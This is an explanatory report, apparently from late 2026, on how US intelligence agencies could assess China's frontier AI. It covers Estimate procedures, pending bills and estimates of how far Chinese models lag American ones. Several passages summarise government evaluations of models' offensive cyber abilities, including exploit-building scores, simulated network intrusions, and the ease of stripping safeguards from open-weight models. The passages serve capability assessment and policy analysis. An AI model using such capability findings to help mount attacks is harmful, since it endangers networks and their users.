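# Intelligence assessment of China's frontier AI: research, chips, diversion and state intentions

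## What is a formal intelligence assessment, and who has asked for one on Chinese AI?

A formal intelligence assessment is a government's considered written judgement on a foreign matter. In it, analysts tell decision-makers what they think is true or likely, how good their evidence is and where they disagree. In the United States, the 18 agencies of the intelligence community produce these assessments, coordinated by the Director of National Intelligence. Their most formal joint judgement is a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). Past NIEs covered Soviet strategic forces, Iraqi weapons and the Iranian nuclear programme.

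China's most advanced AI could be assessed in the same way. Companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent build models that compete with American ones, and the United States restricts which chips they can buy. The officials who set those restrictions need to know how good the models are, what hardware they run on, and what China's leaders want from them. Two bills would require assessments, though each covers only part of the subject. A House bill of December 2025 would order an Estimate on Chinese AI systems, and a Senate bill of May 2026 would require an intelligence assessment before the government licenses exports of AI technology.

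### From request to finished Estimate

A senior official of the executive branch, a senior military official or the chair of a House or Senate committee can request an Estimate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*. The National Intelligence Council, the group of senior analysts that manages the process, can also begin one on its own initiative. The Director of National Intelligence authorises the work.

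The Council's senior officer for the subject then writes the terms of reference, which set the questions, the timetable and each agency's share of the drafting. The agencies comment on them before drafting begins. At this stage a subject like "Chinese AI" becomes a list of things to find out, and a question left off the list may well go unanswered.

The National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), an Estimate whose key judgements (main conclusions) the government released, officially describes the later stages of producing an Estimate. One or more analysts write a first draft, and the Council criticises it. Representatives of the agencies then go through the text line by line. They assign a level of confidence to each key judgement and discuss the quality of the sources with the people who collected the information. The clandestine service checks the draft for sources that the agencies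 have withdrawn or come to doubt. Finally, the heads of the agencies, chaired by the Director, review the whole text. The process normally takes at least several months. The 2002 Estimate on Iraqi weapons took four weeks, and parts of it were badly wrong.

An Estimate can record disagreements between agencies. *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 paper from the Congressional Research Service, explains that the law calls for alternative views wherever the Council thinks them appropriate. These can appear in the main text or in footnotes, while the conclusions remain the Director's official position. In the Iran Estimate, the agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work in 2003 for at least several years, but the Department of Energy and the Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire programme. The agencies also thought that Iran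 would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon at some point between 2010 and 2015, but the State Department's intelligence bureau thought this unlikely before 2013. An Estimate on Chinese AI could likewise record that one agency found the others' figure for Chinese chip output too high.

Intelligence estimates describe foreign developments. The Congressional Research Service points out that they are not net assessments, which compare American and foreign strength directly. This makes it hard for an estimate to address how far behind China is, because a good answer requires a comparison that draws on what American companies have built but not released. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group outside government, argued in its *Memo to the President for Intelligence* (2025) that the agencies still put most of their collection and analysis into traditional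 security threats. It asked for net assessments as part of a shift towards economic and technological competition.

A finished Estimate usually stays secret. Aftergood (2007), in *DNI Discourages Declassification of Intel Estimates*, reported that, as a matter of policy, the Director did not want key judgements declassified and told drafters not to expect it. The Iran judgements came out a few weeks later anyway. Since the Council can start an Estimate without a request and keep it secret, one on Chinese AI may already exist.

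Several other official documents deal with some of the same facts, and readers often take one for another.

| Document | Who writes it | Purpose | Rules for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Estimate | National Intelligence Council with the relevant agencies | A forward-looking judgement on one subject | The intelligence community's analytic standards, with a level of confidence for each key judgement and room for dissents |
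| Annual Threat Assessment | Office of the Director of National Intelligence, for the whole community | A yearly public survey of threats, mainly over the next year | The same standards, in much shorter entries |
| Law-enforcement advisory | The FBI and other investigating bodies | A warning to likely victims, or notice of a criminal method | Investigators' own rules; the analytic standards exempt purely law-enforcement information |
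| Congressional report | A committee's members and staff | Support for oversight or legislation | No common standard; the writers may argue for a policy |

The differences affect how far analysts can rely on a claim. A House committee on China concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had relied at least in part on restricted American chips, as The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* recounts. An Estimate would have to test that finding against the agencies' own sources and attach a confidence level. Criminal cases have a different weakness, because a prosecution for chip smuggling can document a few shipments in detail but provide very little evidence about the total.

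### How analysts express likelihood and confidence

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the rules for all of this analysis in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive requires analysts to be objective, independent of political considerations and timely, to use all available sources, and to follow nine standards of craft. Analysts should describe the quality of their sources, including the chance of deception. They should distinguish information from assumptions and judgements, consider other explanations, and point out where a judgement has changed since the last product on the subject. The directive also warns against avoiding hard judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

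Analysts express likelihood in fixed terms, each of which stands for a range of percentages. There are two sets of terms for the same seven ranges.

| First set of terms | Second set of terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable, probably | 55–80% |
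| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts rate their confidence in a judgement, based on the evidence and reasoning behind it, separately from the likelihood of the event. The directive does not define the three confidence levels, and the usual definitions come from a text box that the National Intelligence Council prints in its Estimates. High confidence generally means that the information is of high quality or that the question allows a solid answer, though the judgement can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is doubtful or too fragmentary for firm inference, or that the analysts have serious concerns about the sources.

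An analyst may therefore judge an event likely but have low confidence in that judgement, for example because the only report of it comes from one person with a motive to lie. The two scales constrain each other a little. "Almost certainly, with low confidence" makes no sense, because weak evidence cannot support near-certainty.

ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. In the Iran Estimate, which predates this rule, the agencies combined them, assessing "with low confidence that Iran probably has imported" some weapons-usable material. A hurried reader could take that as a weak "probably" or a strong one.

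An invented judgement on Chinese AI shows what the rules are for. Here it is written badly:

> We assess with high confidence that China will probably catch up with the United States in AI soon, thanks to smuggled chips.

The sentence mixes the two scales. "Catch up" has no measure and "soon" has no date, so no later event could prove the analysts wrong. The remark about smuggled chips is a second judgement, with no likelihood or source of its own. A better version, equally invented, might run:

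> Before the end of 2027, a Chinese company will probably release a model that equals the best American model on sale at the end of 2026 on a fixed set of coding and mathematics tests. We have moderate confidence in this judgement. Results on public tests are plentiful and outsiders can repeat them, but we know little about models the companies haven't released. We assume the companies will have at least as much computing power as they have today. We would reconsider if they released no new models for six months.

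The analysts now commit to a probability between 55 and 80% when they write "probably". The reader can see the main assumption and the largest gap, and anyone can check the result in January 2028.

Practice falls short of this standard. A practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments wrote in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny share of them used the directive's scale. Analysts write "likely" and "unlikely" and leave out the percentages. The same writer thinks the bands are too fine for forecasts of human behaviour. That objection is fair for forecasts of what a government will decide, but weaker for estimates of how many chips a factory can make.

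### Capability, intention and the terms of the subject

Those two questions illustrate the distinction between capability, which is what a country can do now or by some date, and intention, which is what its leaders mean to do. The National Intelligence Council considered both in the Iran Estimate. The agencies had high confidence that Iran had the scientific, technical and industrial capacity to produce nuclear weapons eventually. They admitted that they did not know whether it currently intended to, and that they lacked the intelligence to judge whether the halt would last. They also thought a ten-year horizon better suited to estimating capabilities, because intentions are harder to estimate that far ahead.

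The drafters took care not to assume that Iran wanted a weapon. An equivalent assessment of Chinese AI would leave open whether China's leaders want the most powerful general AI as soon as possible, or mainly want useful AI spread through factories and government offices. Large chip purchases are consistent with either aim.

Assessments of AI capability start with frontier models, which are those at or near the best general capability available at the time, so the standard rises as better models are released. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, also called weights, which are the many numbers that determine its output. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model. Others, including DeepSeek, publish the weights, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs so that it acquires some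 of the other's abilities. It makes it harder to estimate what a lab could have done alone. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary.

Training and running models takes computing power, or compute, which comes from AI chips, processors built for AI calculations. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones. Its Hopper generation includes the H100, H800, H20 and H200, and the next generation, Blackwell, includes the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300. The Chinese company Huawei makes a rival series, Ascend. One chip can be several times faster than another, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Ten chips that each have half the power of an H100 count as five H100-equivalents.

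Export controls require a government licence to send listed goods or technology to certain countries or users. Washington has applied them to advanced AI chips for China since 2022 and has changed the terms several times. Diversion is the movement of controlled chips to a place, user or use that the rules do not allow, and smuggling is concealed diversion. A Chinese firm can also rent chips in another country and use them over a network, which is called remote access. It needs to be counted separately because the chips never enter China and the use may be lawful.

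### What Congress has asked for

The plainest public request is the U.S. House of Representatives' *China AI Threat Assessment Act* (2025), or H.R. 6909. Eugene Vindman, a Democrat, and August Pfluger, a Republican, introduced it on 18 December 2025. It would give the Director of National Intelligence 180 days from enactment to send Congress an Estimate on AI systems that Chinese entities develop or deploy. The Estimate would have to cover five things:

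- whether commercial Chinese systems have built-in bias, including logic that targets people by ethnicity, religion, political views or nationality
- the systems' training data, architectures and intended uses
- their possible use against the United States or its allies for influence operations, surveillance or information manipulation
- the risks that their worldwide spread poses to democratic norms, civil liberties and military decision-making
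- recommendations on how the agencies and American allies should monitor and counter harmful uses.

These questions are mostly about how Chinese AI affects the people who use it or live under it. The list omits chips, the sources of Chinese research progress, the labs' dependence on the state and the leadership's aims. The item on training data and architectures comes closest to covering how good the models are, but it doesn't require an assessment of that. The bill also defines AI very broadly, as any software that performs tasks requiring human-like cognition, so it would cover face-recognition cameras as well as frontier models. The five elements are a minimum, however, and the Council could add the missing subjects in its terms of reference.

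The fifth element fits poorly with the agencies' role. The U.S. Intelligence Community describes its job as reporting on the activities, capabilities, plans and intentions of foreign powers, and says it makes no policy recommendations. Agencies can probably advise on how they should monitor Chinese AI, but advice on how allies should counter it looks much more like policy.

The Congressional Research Service describes two past attempts by Congress to require an Estimate by law. A defence act for fiscal year 2007 required one on Iran, and the agencies produced it. When a House bill for the following year demanded an Estimate on climate change, the Bush administration objected that Congress should make such requests through ordinary dialogue with the agencies, and the negotiators dropped the requirement. In the present Congress, an earlier House intelligence bill had a section on an Estimate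 of China's advances in biotechnology.

H.R. 6909 went to the House Intelligence Committee the day it was introduced, and its published text shows no later action. If it has not become law when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), or S. 4615, is the Senate version of the yearly law that authorises the intelligence agencies' spending. Section 709 would require a written assessment at least 90 days before the Secretary of Commerce grants a licence to export AI technology, and also before the United States joins an AI agreement with a foreign government. The Director of National Intelligence, acting through the National Intelligence Council, would send it to the President and the congressional intelligence committees. "AI technology"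 here means the weights of American models, chipmaking equipment, and the advanced chips and computers on two entries of the export control list.

Much of section 709 concerns leakage. The agencies would examine the recipient country's export controls, its commercial and government ties with China and Russia, and any actual or suspected transfers of AI technology to them. They would judge how onward transfer would affect the American lead over China, and whether anyone could detect a leak in near real time. They would also describe the likely end uses, including military and surveillance uses. Section 709 specifies an unclassified form, with a classified annex if needed, while H.R. 6909 does not address classification.

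The assessments would contain good material on diversion, but each would cover only the country the licence was for, such as a Gulf state or Malaysia. Nobody would have to add up the cases to estimate how much compute reaches China, or relate that estimate to what Chinese labs can do with it. As the section is worded, every licence in the category requires an assessment, so the Council could also have many short assessments to write and less time for a long one.

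The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes Section 603, which concerns method, as putting Directive 203 into law. It changes the directive's "should" to "shall" in many places. It would require most products to include a section explaining their sourcing, uncertainties, assumptions and alternatives, with exceptions for texts under 300 words and for the President's daily briefing. But the percentage bands would stay in the directive, where a Director can revise them, and Section 603 does not repeat the ban on stating confidence and likelihood in one sentence.

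In another request that bears on China, the committee's report directs counterintelligence officials and the FBI to set up exchanges with AI developers. Among other topics, they are to ask about foreign entities extracting a model's capabilities to improve their own models. That would give the agencies evidence from companies about distillation, which they could hardly get elsewhere.

The Senate placed S. 4615 on its calendar on 20 May 2026, and the committee's report followed on 5 August. Neither the bill nor the report records a vote of the full Senate. The House Intelligence Committee passed its own version on 20 July. Its chairman, Rick Crawford, spoke of a strong focus on "the global AI race", but the committee's summary deals mainly with the agencies' own use of AI, including more money for frontier models, a chief AI officer and a larger role for the National Security Agency's AI security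 centre. The summary lists no assessment of Chinese AI and no provision like section 709.

The two chambers would have to agree on a single text, and provisions often disappear at that stage. According to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*, the House's reforms to open-source intelligence (intelligence from published material) were left out of the previous year's final act. The House committee writes most of its bill in private, and the Senate committee attaches a classified annex to its report. A request for a study of Chinese AI could be in a part of either document that the public cannot see.

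### What the executive branch has asked for and published

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes a general instruction for agencies to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, but it does not require them to produce a document.

In October 2026 President Trump appointed the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", named after the administration's official term for AI, "super intelligence". Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* says the force will coordinate federal efforts to keep the American lead. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and the government's role in managing it, is due within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027. The announced members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the federal personnel office, which suggests the report will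 be more a domestic policy paper than an intelligence product.

Clayton has spoken about China in that role, in general terms. *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying, after the Force's first meeting, that the Chinese, Russians, Iranians and North Koreans "all have significant technical capability". This television remark groups China with North Korea and does not indicate the size of the gap between Chinese and American models.

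The agencies' considered public view is in ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), published on 18 March. This annual survey, required by law, covers the most direct and serious threats, mainly over the next year. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found AI far more prominent in it than in the two previous editions. The agencies call China "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI. They report that China is driving adoption at scale at home and abroad, which they attribute to its large talent pool, extensive data, government funding and growing foreign partnerships. They also judge that other powers' progress is challenging American economic competitiveness and security advantages.

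The Cipher Brief reports that the agencies judge that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030. The 2025 edition gave the same date and described a "multifaceted, national-level strategy" for achieving that goal.

An official deciding on a chip licence could do little with these judgements. The published sentences include no likelihood terms or confidence levels. "Most capable competitor" could describe China whether it is three months or three years behind. The sentence on adoption lists talent, data, funding and partnerships without ranking them, and it omits compute. Readers also cannot tell whether the 2030 aim comes from Chinese public documents or from secret reporting. Defense One found almost nothing in the 2026 edition about influence operations, which H.R. 6909 makes a required subject and which officials had discussed at length in 2024.

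### The questions a full assessment would have to answer

H.R. 6909, section 709 and the Threat Assessment leave most of the subject uncovered, even when put together. Terms of reference for a full Estimate on China's frontier AI would need at least these questions:

1. How far are the best Chinese models behind the best American ones, on which kinds of task, and is the distance growing or shrinking?
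2. What drives progress inside China: researchers, methods, data, money, electricity, or competition among the labs?
3. How much of that progress depends on distillation from American models, or on theft?
4. How many AI chips can China make, how good are they, and what limits production?
5. What American computing power can Chinese firms lawfully buy, or rent by remote access?
6. How many restricted chips reach China through diversion, and by which routes?
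7. Which chips trained the leading Chinese models, and how much compute does the country have in all, in H100-equivalents?
8. How far does the Chinese state pay for the labs, supply them and direct their work?
9. What do China's leaders want from AI, do they seek AGI in particular, and what would change their course?
10. For each answer, how good is the evidence, where do the agencies disagree, and what new information would alter the judgement?

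## How far behind the American frontier are Chinese models?

Estimates from 2026 mostly put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones, and several put them six or seven months behind. Two headlines from the same year contradict each other, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The disagreement arises partly because people use the word "gap" to mean a difference in test scores, a length of time, or the verdict of government testers who ran the models themselves.

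The Chinese models discussed here come mainly from four companies. DeepSeek makes the V4 series, Moonshot AI makes Kimi, Alibaba makes Qwen, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes GLM. Testers usually compare them with OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, which include Opus, Fable and Mythos.

### Differences in score

The simplest measure is the difference between the best American and the best Chinese score on the same date. The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. In April 2026 Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, citing Stanford University's yearly AI Index. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 9% for May and 6% for June, after an average of 10 to 15% over the previous 12 months. In October the state newspaper China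 Daily put the gap at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) and called it the lowest on record.

Each of these figures depends on its own choice of tests and way of combining them, so they can't belong to one series. If they did, the gap would have more than tripled between April and May, and October's "record" would be higher than April's figure.

A difference in percentage points also shrinks when a test becomes too easy. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a set of graduate-level science questions and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 93%. On rewriting a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. The science questions no longer separate good models from better ones, and an average that includes many such tests will make any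 two leading models look close.

### Months behind

A more useful measure is the lag in time, meaning how long ago an American model first reached the score that the best Chinese model has now. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. For each benchmark, an S-shaped curve relates a model's place on the scale to its expected score on that benchmark. The index can therefore keep rising after individual tests have become too easy. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

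Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That rate converts points into time:

lag in months = 12 × deficit in points ÷ points gained per year

The frontier rises by 14 points a year, so a Chinese model 7 points below it is 12 × 7 ÷ 14 = 6 months behind. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by only 6 points a year, and the same gap would have meant 14 months. If the frontier rose by 28 points a year, the gap would mean 3 months.

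The conversion assumes that the frontier advances at a steady pace, but that pace has changed before. According to Epoch AI, for example, progress sped up by about 90% in April 2024. In the hypothetical example below, the American frontier doubles its pace to 28 points a year while Chinese labs continue at 14.

| | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Deficit in points | Time since an American model had the Chinese score |
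|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 150 | 143 | 7 | 6 months |
| After 6 months | 164 | 150 | 14 | 6 months |
| After 12 months | 178 | 157 | 21 | 9 months |

The deficit in points doubles in the first half-year, but the lag in months stays the same because the Chinese labs are still passing scores that American labs reached at the old pace. An official who tracked only the lag in months would notice the change half a year late. If the Chinese labs also doubled their pace and stayed exactly six months behind, the deficit would still grow to 14 points. The blogger thezvi makes a similar point about 2026 in *On Kimi K3*, writing that China was fewer months behind than before, but that more progress now happens each month.

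Real models also appear at irregular intervals, and their scores rarely match exactly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that counting from the first American model above the Chinese score understates the lag, while counting from the last American model below it overstates the lag. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through the American scores. The table applies two of these methods to Epoch's data of 1 September 2026, with results rounded to the nearest half-month.

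| Chinese model | Release | ECI score | Lag from the first American model at or above it | Lag on Epoch's trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 149.2 | 8½ months | 9 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 152.0 | 7 months | 8½ months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 4½ months | 5 months |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August 2026 | 156.4 | 5 months | 6½ months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | 13 August 2026 | 155.2 | 6 months | 8 months |

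The choice of method changes the estimated lag for the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro by two months. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to a lag of about three to seven months on the trend line. Estimates of "about four months" and "about seven" may therefore be compatible.

Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. The data end in December 2025, so the estimate doesn't cover Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. In a later comparison, Epoch AI found that open-weight models, whose leaders are mostly Chinese, had lagged by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. An assessment would have to state which of these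 two averages it used, because they come from the same page but imply quite different lags.

### What government testers found

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. It downloads the weights of Chinese models and runs them on cloud servers it controls, so it does not have to rely on developers' published scores. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. That November, it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

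The centre's most detailed estimate of a lag concerns DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) tested it on nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed itself to the set of tests beforehand, which prevented it from picking those on which the model did badly. It then combined the results with a method from school examinations, item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

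p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. That gap means GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own report suggested a lag of about two months, since its model was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the tests DeepSeek chose.

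Epoch, a research group outside government, used a different index and reached nearly the same result as the government. Its data put DeepSeek V4 Pro just below GPT-5 and almost exactly level with GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap American model that CAISI also found to be of similar ability. Support from outside government matters because The Decoder remarks that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, decides on chip licences.

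Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better. In July CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2. Its cybersecurity ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older than GLM-5.2. The percentages below come from the July evaluation. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's result on the security puzzles from a sample.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
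|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Security puzzles (CTF-Archive Diamond) | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
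| Building attacks on a browser engine (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The Chinese models match the American ones on mathematics and science questions but are far behind on tasks that take many steps on a computer.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested only the cyber abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest models did so in 20 of 41 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between 28 and 29.

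Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. Their simulation had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark, so it is less certain than the scores for other models.

### Rankings since July 2026

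Kimi K3 was the strongest argument that China had caught up. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, placed it third in July, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China "has caught up". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he thought the release overturned the common belief that China was six to eight months behind.

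By mid-September Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released stronger models. The fall is less dramatic than it looks, because a rank shows how many models are better but not by how much. Three American companies can push a Chinese model down six places by each releasing two slightly better models. The July ranking was equally weak evidence that China had caught up, because it was taken on the day Moonshot released its best model, when the measured gap is smallest.

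Z.ai followed in August with GLM-5.3. It came second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult software projects, but KrASIA cautions that this does not make it Fable 5's equal in general. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks for further safety work.

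By late November the outlook for China was less favourable. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind the American frontier, as export controls and a crackdown on distillation put pressure on the labs.

### Why the estimates differ

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at six and a half. Such agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because writers on the subject often use the same Epoch index. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, allowed for a gap of 3 to 12 months in a report that Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026).

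Much of the spread in estimates comes from the choice of test. Kimi K3 came first in a ranking of website design and other front-end code based on people's votes for the result they prefer. The Decoder reports that it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a collection of expert-level mathematics, while some American models come close to 90%. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests by two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, in which GLM-5.2 performed as well as leading American models. CAISI found it clearly weaker than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The firms tested how well it investigated incidents and found vulnerabilities, while CAISI also tested the harder task of turning a known vulnerability into a working attack.

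Training data can also raise scores, because a model that has seen a test's questions during training, or many like them, will do better on the test than on real work. Distillation from American models may have a similar effect. This would explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro was only 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified but 34 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 did much worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

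Contamination is probably not the whole explanation, however. CAISI's security puzzles are public, and the Chinese models did badly on those too. Both PortBench and the puzzles require models to work through many steps on their own, so the type of task may matter as much as whether it is secret. An analyst could separate the two causes by testing the models on short questions that no lab has seen. If the Chinese models fell behind on those as well, contamination would be the better explanation.

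The gap also depends on which American models are included. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro only with public releases. Its July evaluation included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public. Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, while the best public model in the table scored 41%. CAISI also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers get less from them than the scores suggest.

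The gap may look different again when measured by cost per task. Kimi K3's scores come from runs at maximum effort, and thezvi notes that in these runs it typically generates far more text than its American rivals. But Chinese models have low prices. On the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared their costs, DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, and it was cheaper on five. Cost may matter more than eight months of progress to a company that must process millions of documents, or to an attacker who can tolerate failing nine times out of ten.

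These differences matter most for cybersecurity, where the sharpest claim comes from two committees of the House of Representatives. After an investigation that began in April 2026, the Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month lag "no longer holds". They cite an American developer, unnamed in that passage, which reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model (probably GLM-5.3, judging by the date) could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

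A five-month gap is close to a six-month one, so the evidence does not show that China has caught up in cybersecurity, though it is consistent with the gap narrowing. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The committees' stronger point is about access. Anthropic can decide who uses Mythos Preview, but anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards. What matters for defenders is the time between learning of a capability and attackers being able to get it, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes UK AISI's warning that this period is getting shorter.

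It is harder to tell whether the general gap is widening. CAISI's chart in May showed it growing, while Artificial Analysis showed it roughly constant. Epoch's scores imply that it shrank between DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and Kimi K3 in July, but the Qwen and DeepSeek models released in August were further behind than Kimi K3 had been. Given so few releases and such wide margins of error, the evidence fits a lag varying around six or seven months better than a steady trend in either direction. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that evaluations showed Chinese models behind throughout the past year, while many people in Washington still believed that China was catching up. She argues that they also count other things when they judge the gap, such as China's electricity supply and number of engineers.

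### Released models as evidence about hidden ones

All of these figures compare models that outsiders can test. An intelligence assessment would also want to know what each side has built and kept to itself. The release dates are a poor guide to that, because labs hold finished models back for different lengths of time:

lag in development = lag in release + American holding time − Chinese holding time

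Suppose an American lab finishes a model and releases it three months later. A Chinese lab finishes an equally capable model eight months after the American lab did and releases it after one month. The releases are six months apart, but the American lab was eight months ahead.

The limited evidence on how long labs hold models before release suggests that the American lead in development is longer than the lead in releases. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public, whereas Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by only two weeks. Neither case shows how long labs typically hold a model. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, the gap measured by foreign testers would grow even if Chinese labs kept improving as fast as before, and it could then exceed the American lead in development.

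Public tests of the best released Chinese model can establish the minimum level of Chinese ability with high confidence, but not the maximum. One can reasonably argue that no Chinese company is hiding a much better model, since DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai compete for customers and any of them would gain from selling one. This argument does not apply to a military or state laboratory, which has nothing to sell. To look for a hidden programme there, the agencies would need other evidence, such as large clusters of chips that serve no known product, or researchers who stop publishing.

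## What drives AI progress inside China?

China's best-documented domestic strengths in AI are a large workforce of researchers trained in China and efficient methods that its labs publish and adopt from one another. Private capital is much scarcer than in the United States. Electricity is plentiful, but it only helps labs that have chips to run. Industrial customers give the labs a reason to make models cheap, though there is little evidence that these customers speed up frontier work.

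A lab can improve its models by using more compute, using compute more efficiently, or finding better training data. Money and electricity mainly add compute, while researchers supply methods and data. Distillation from American models also contributes, but that progress comes from abroad.

### Researchers trained and kept at home

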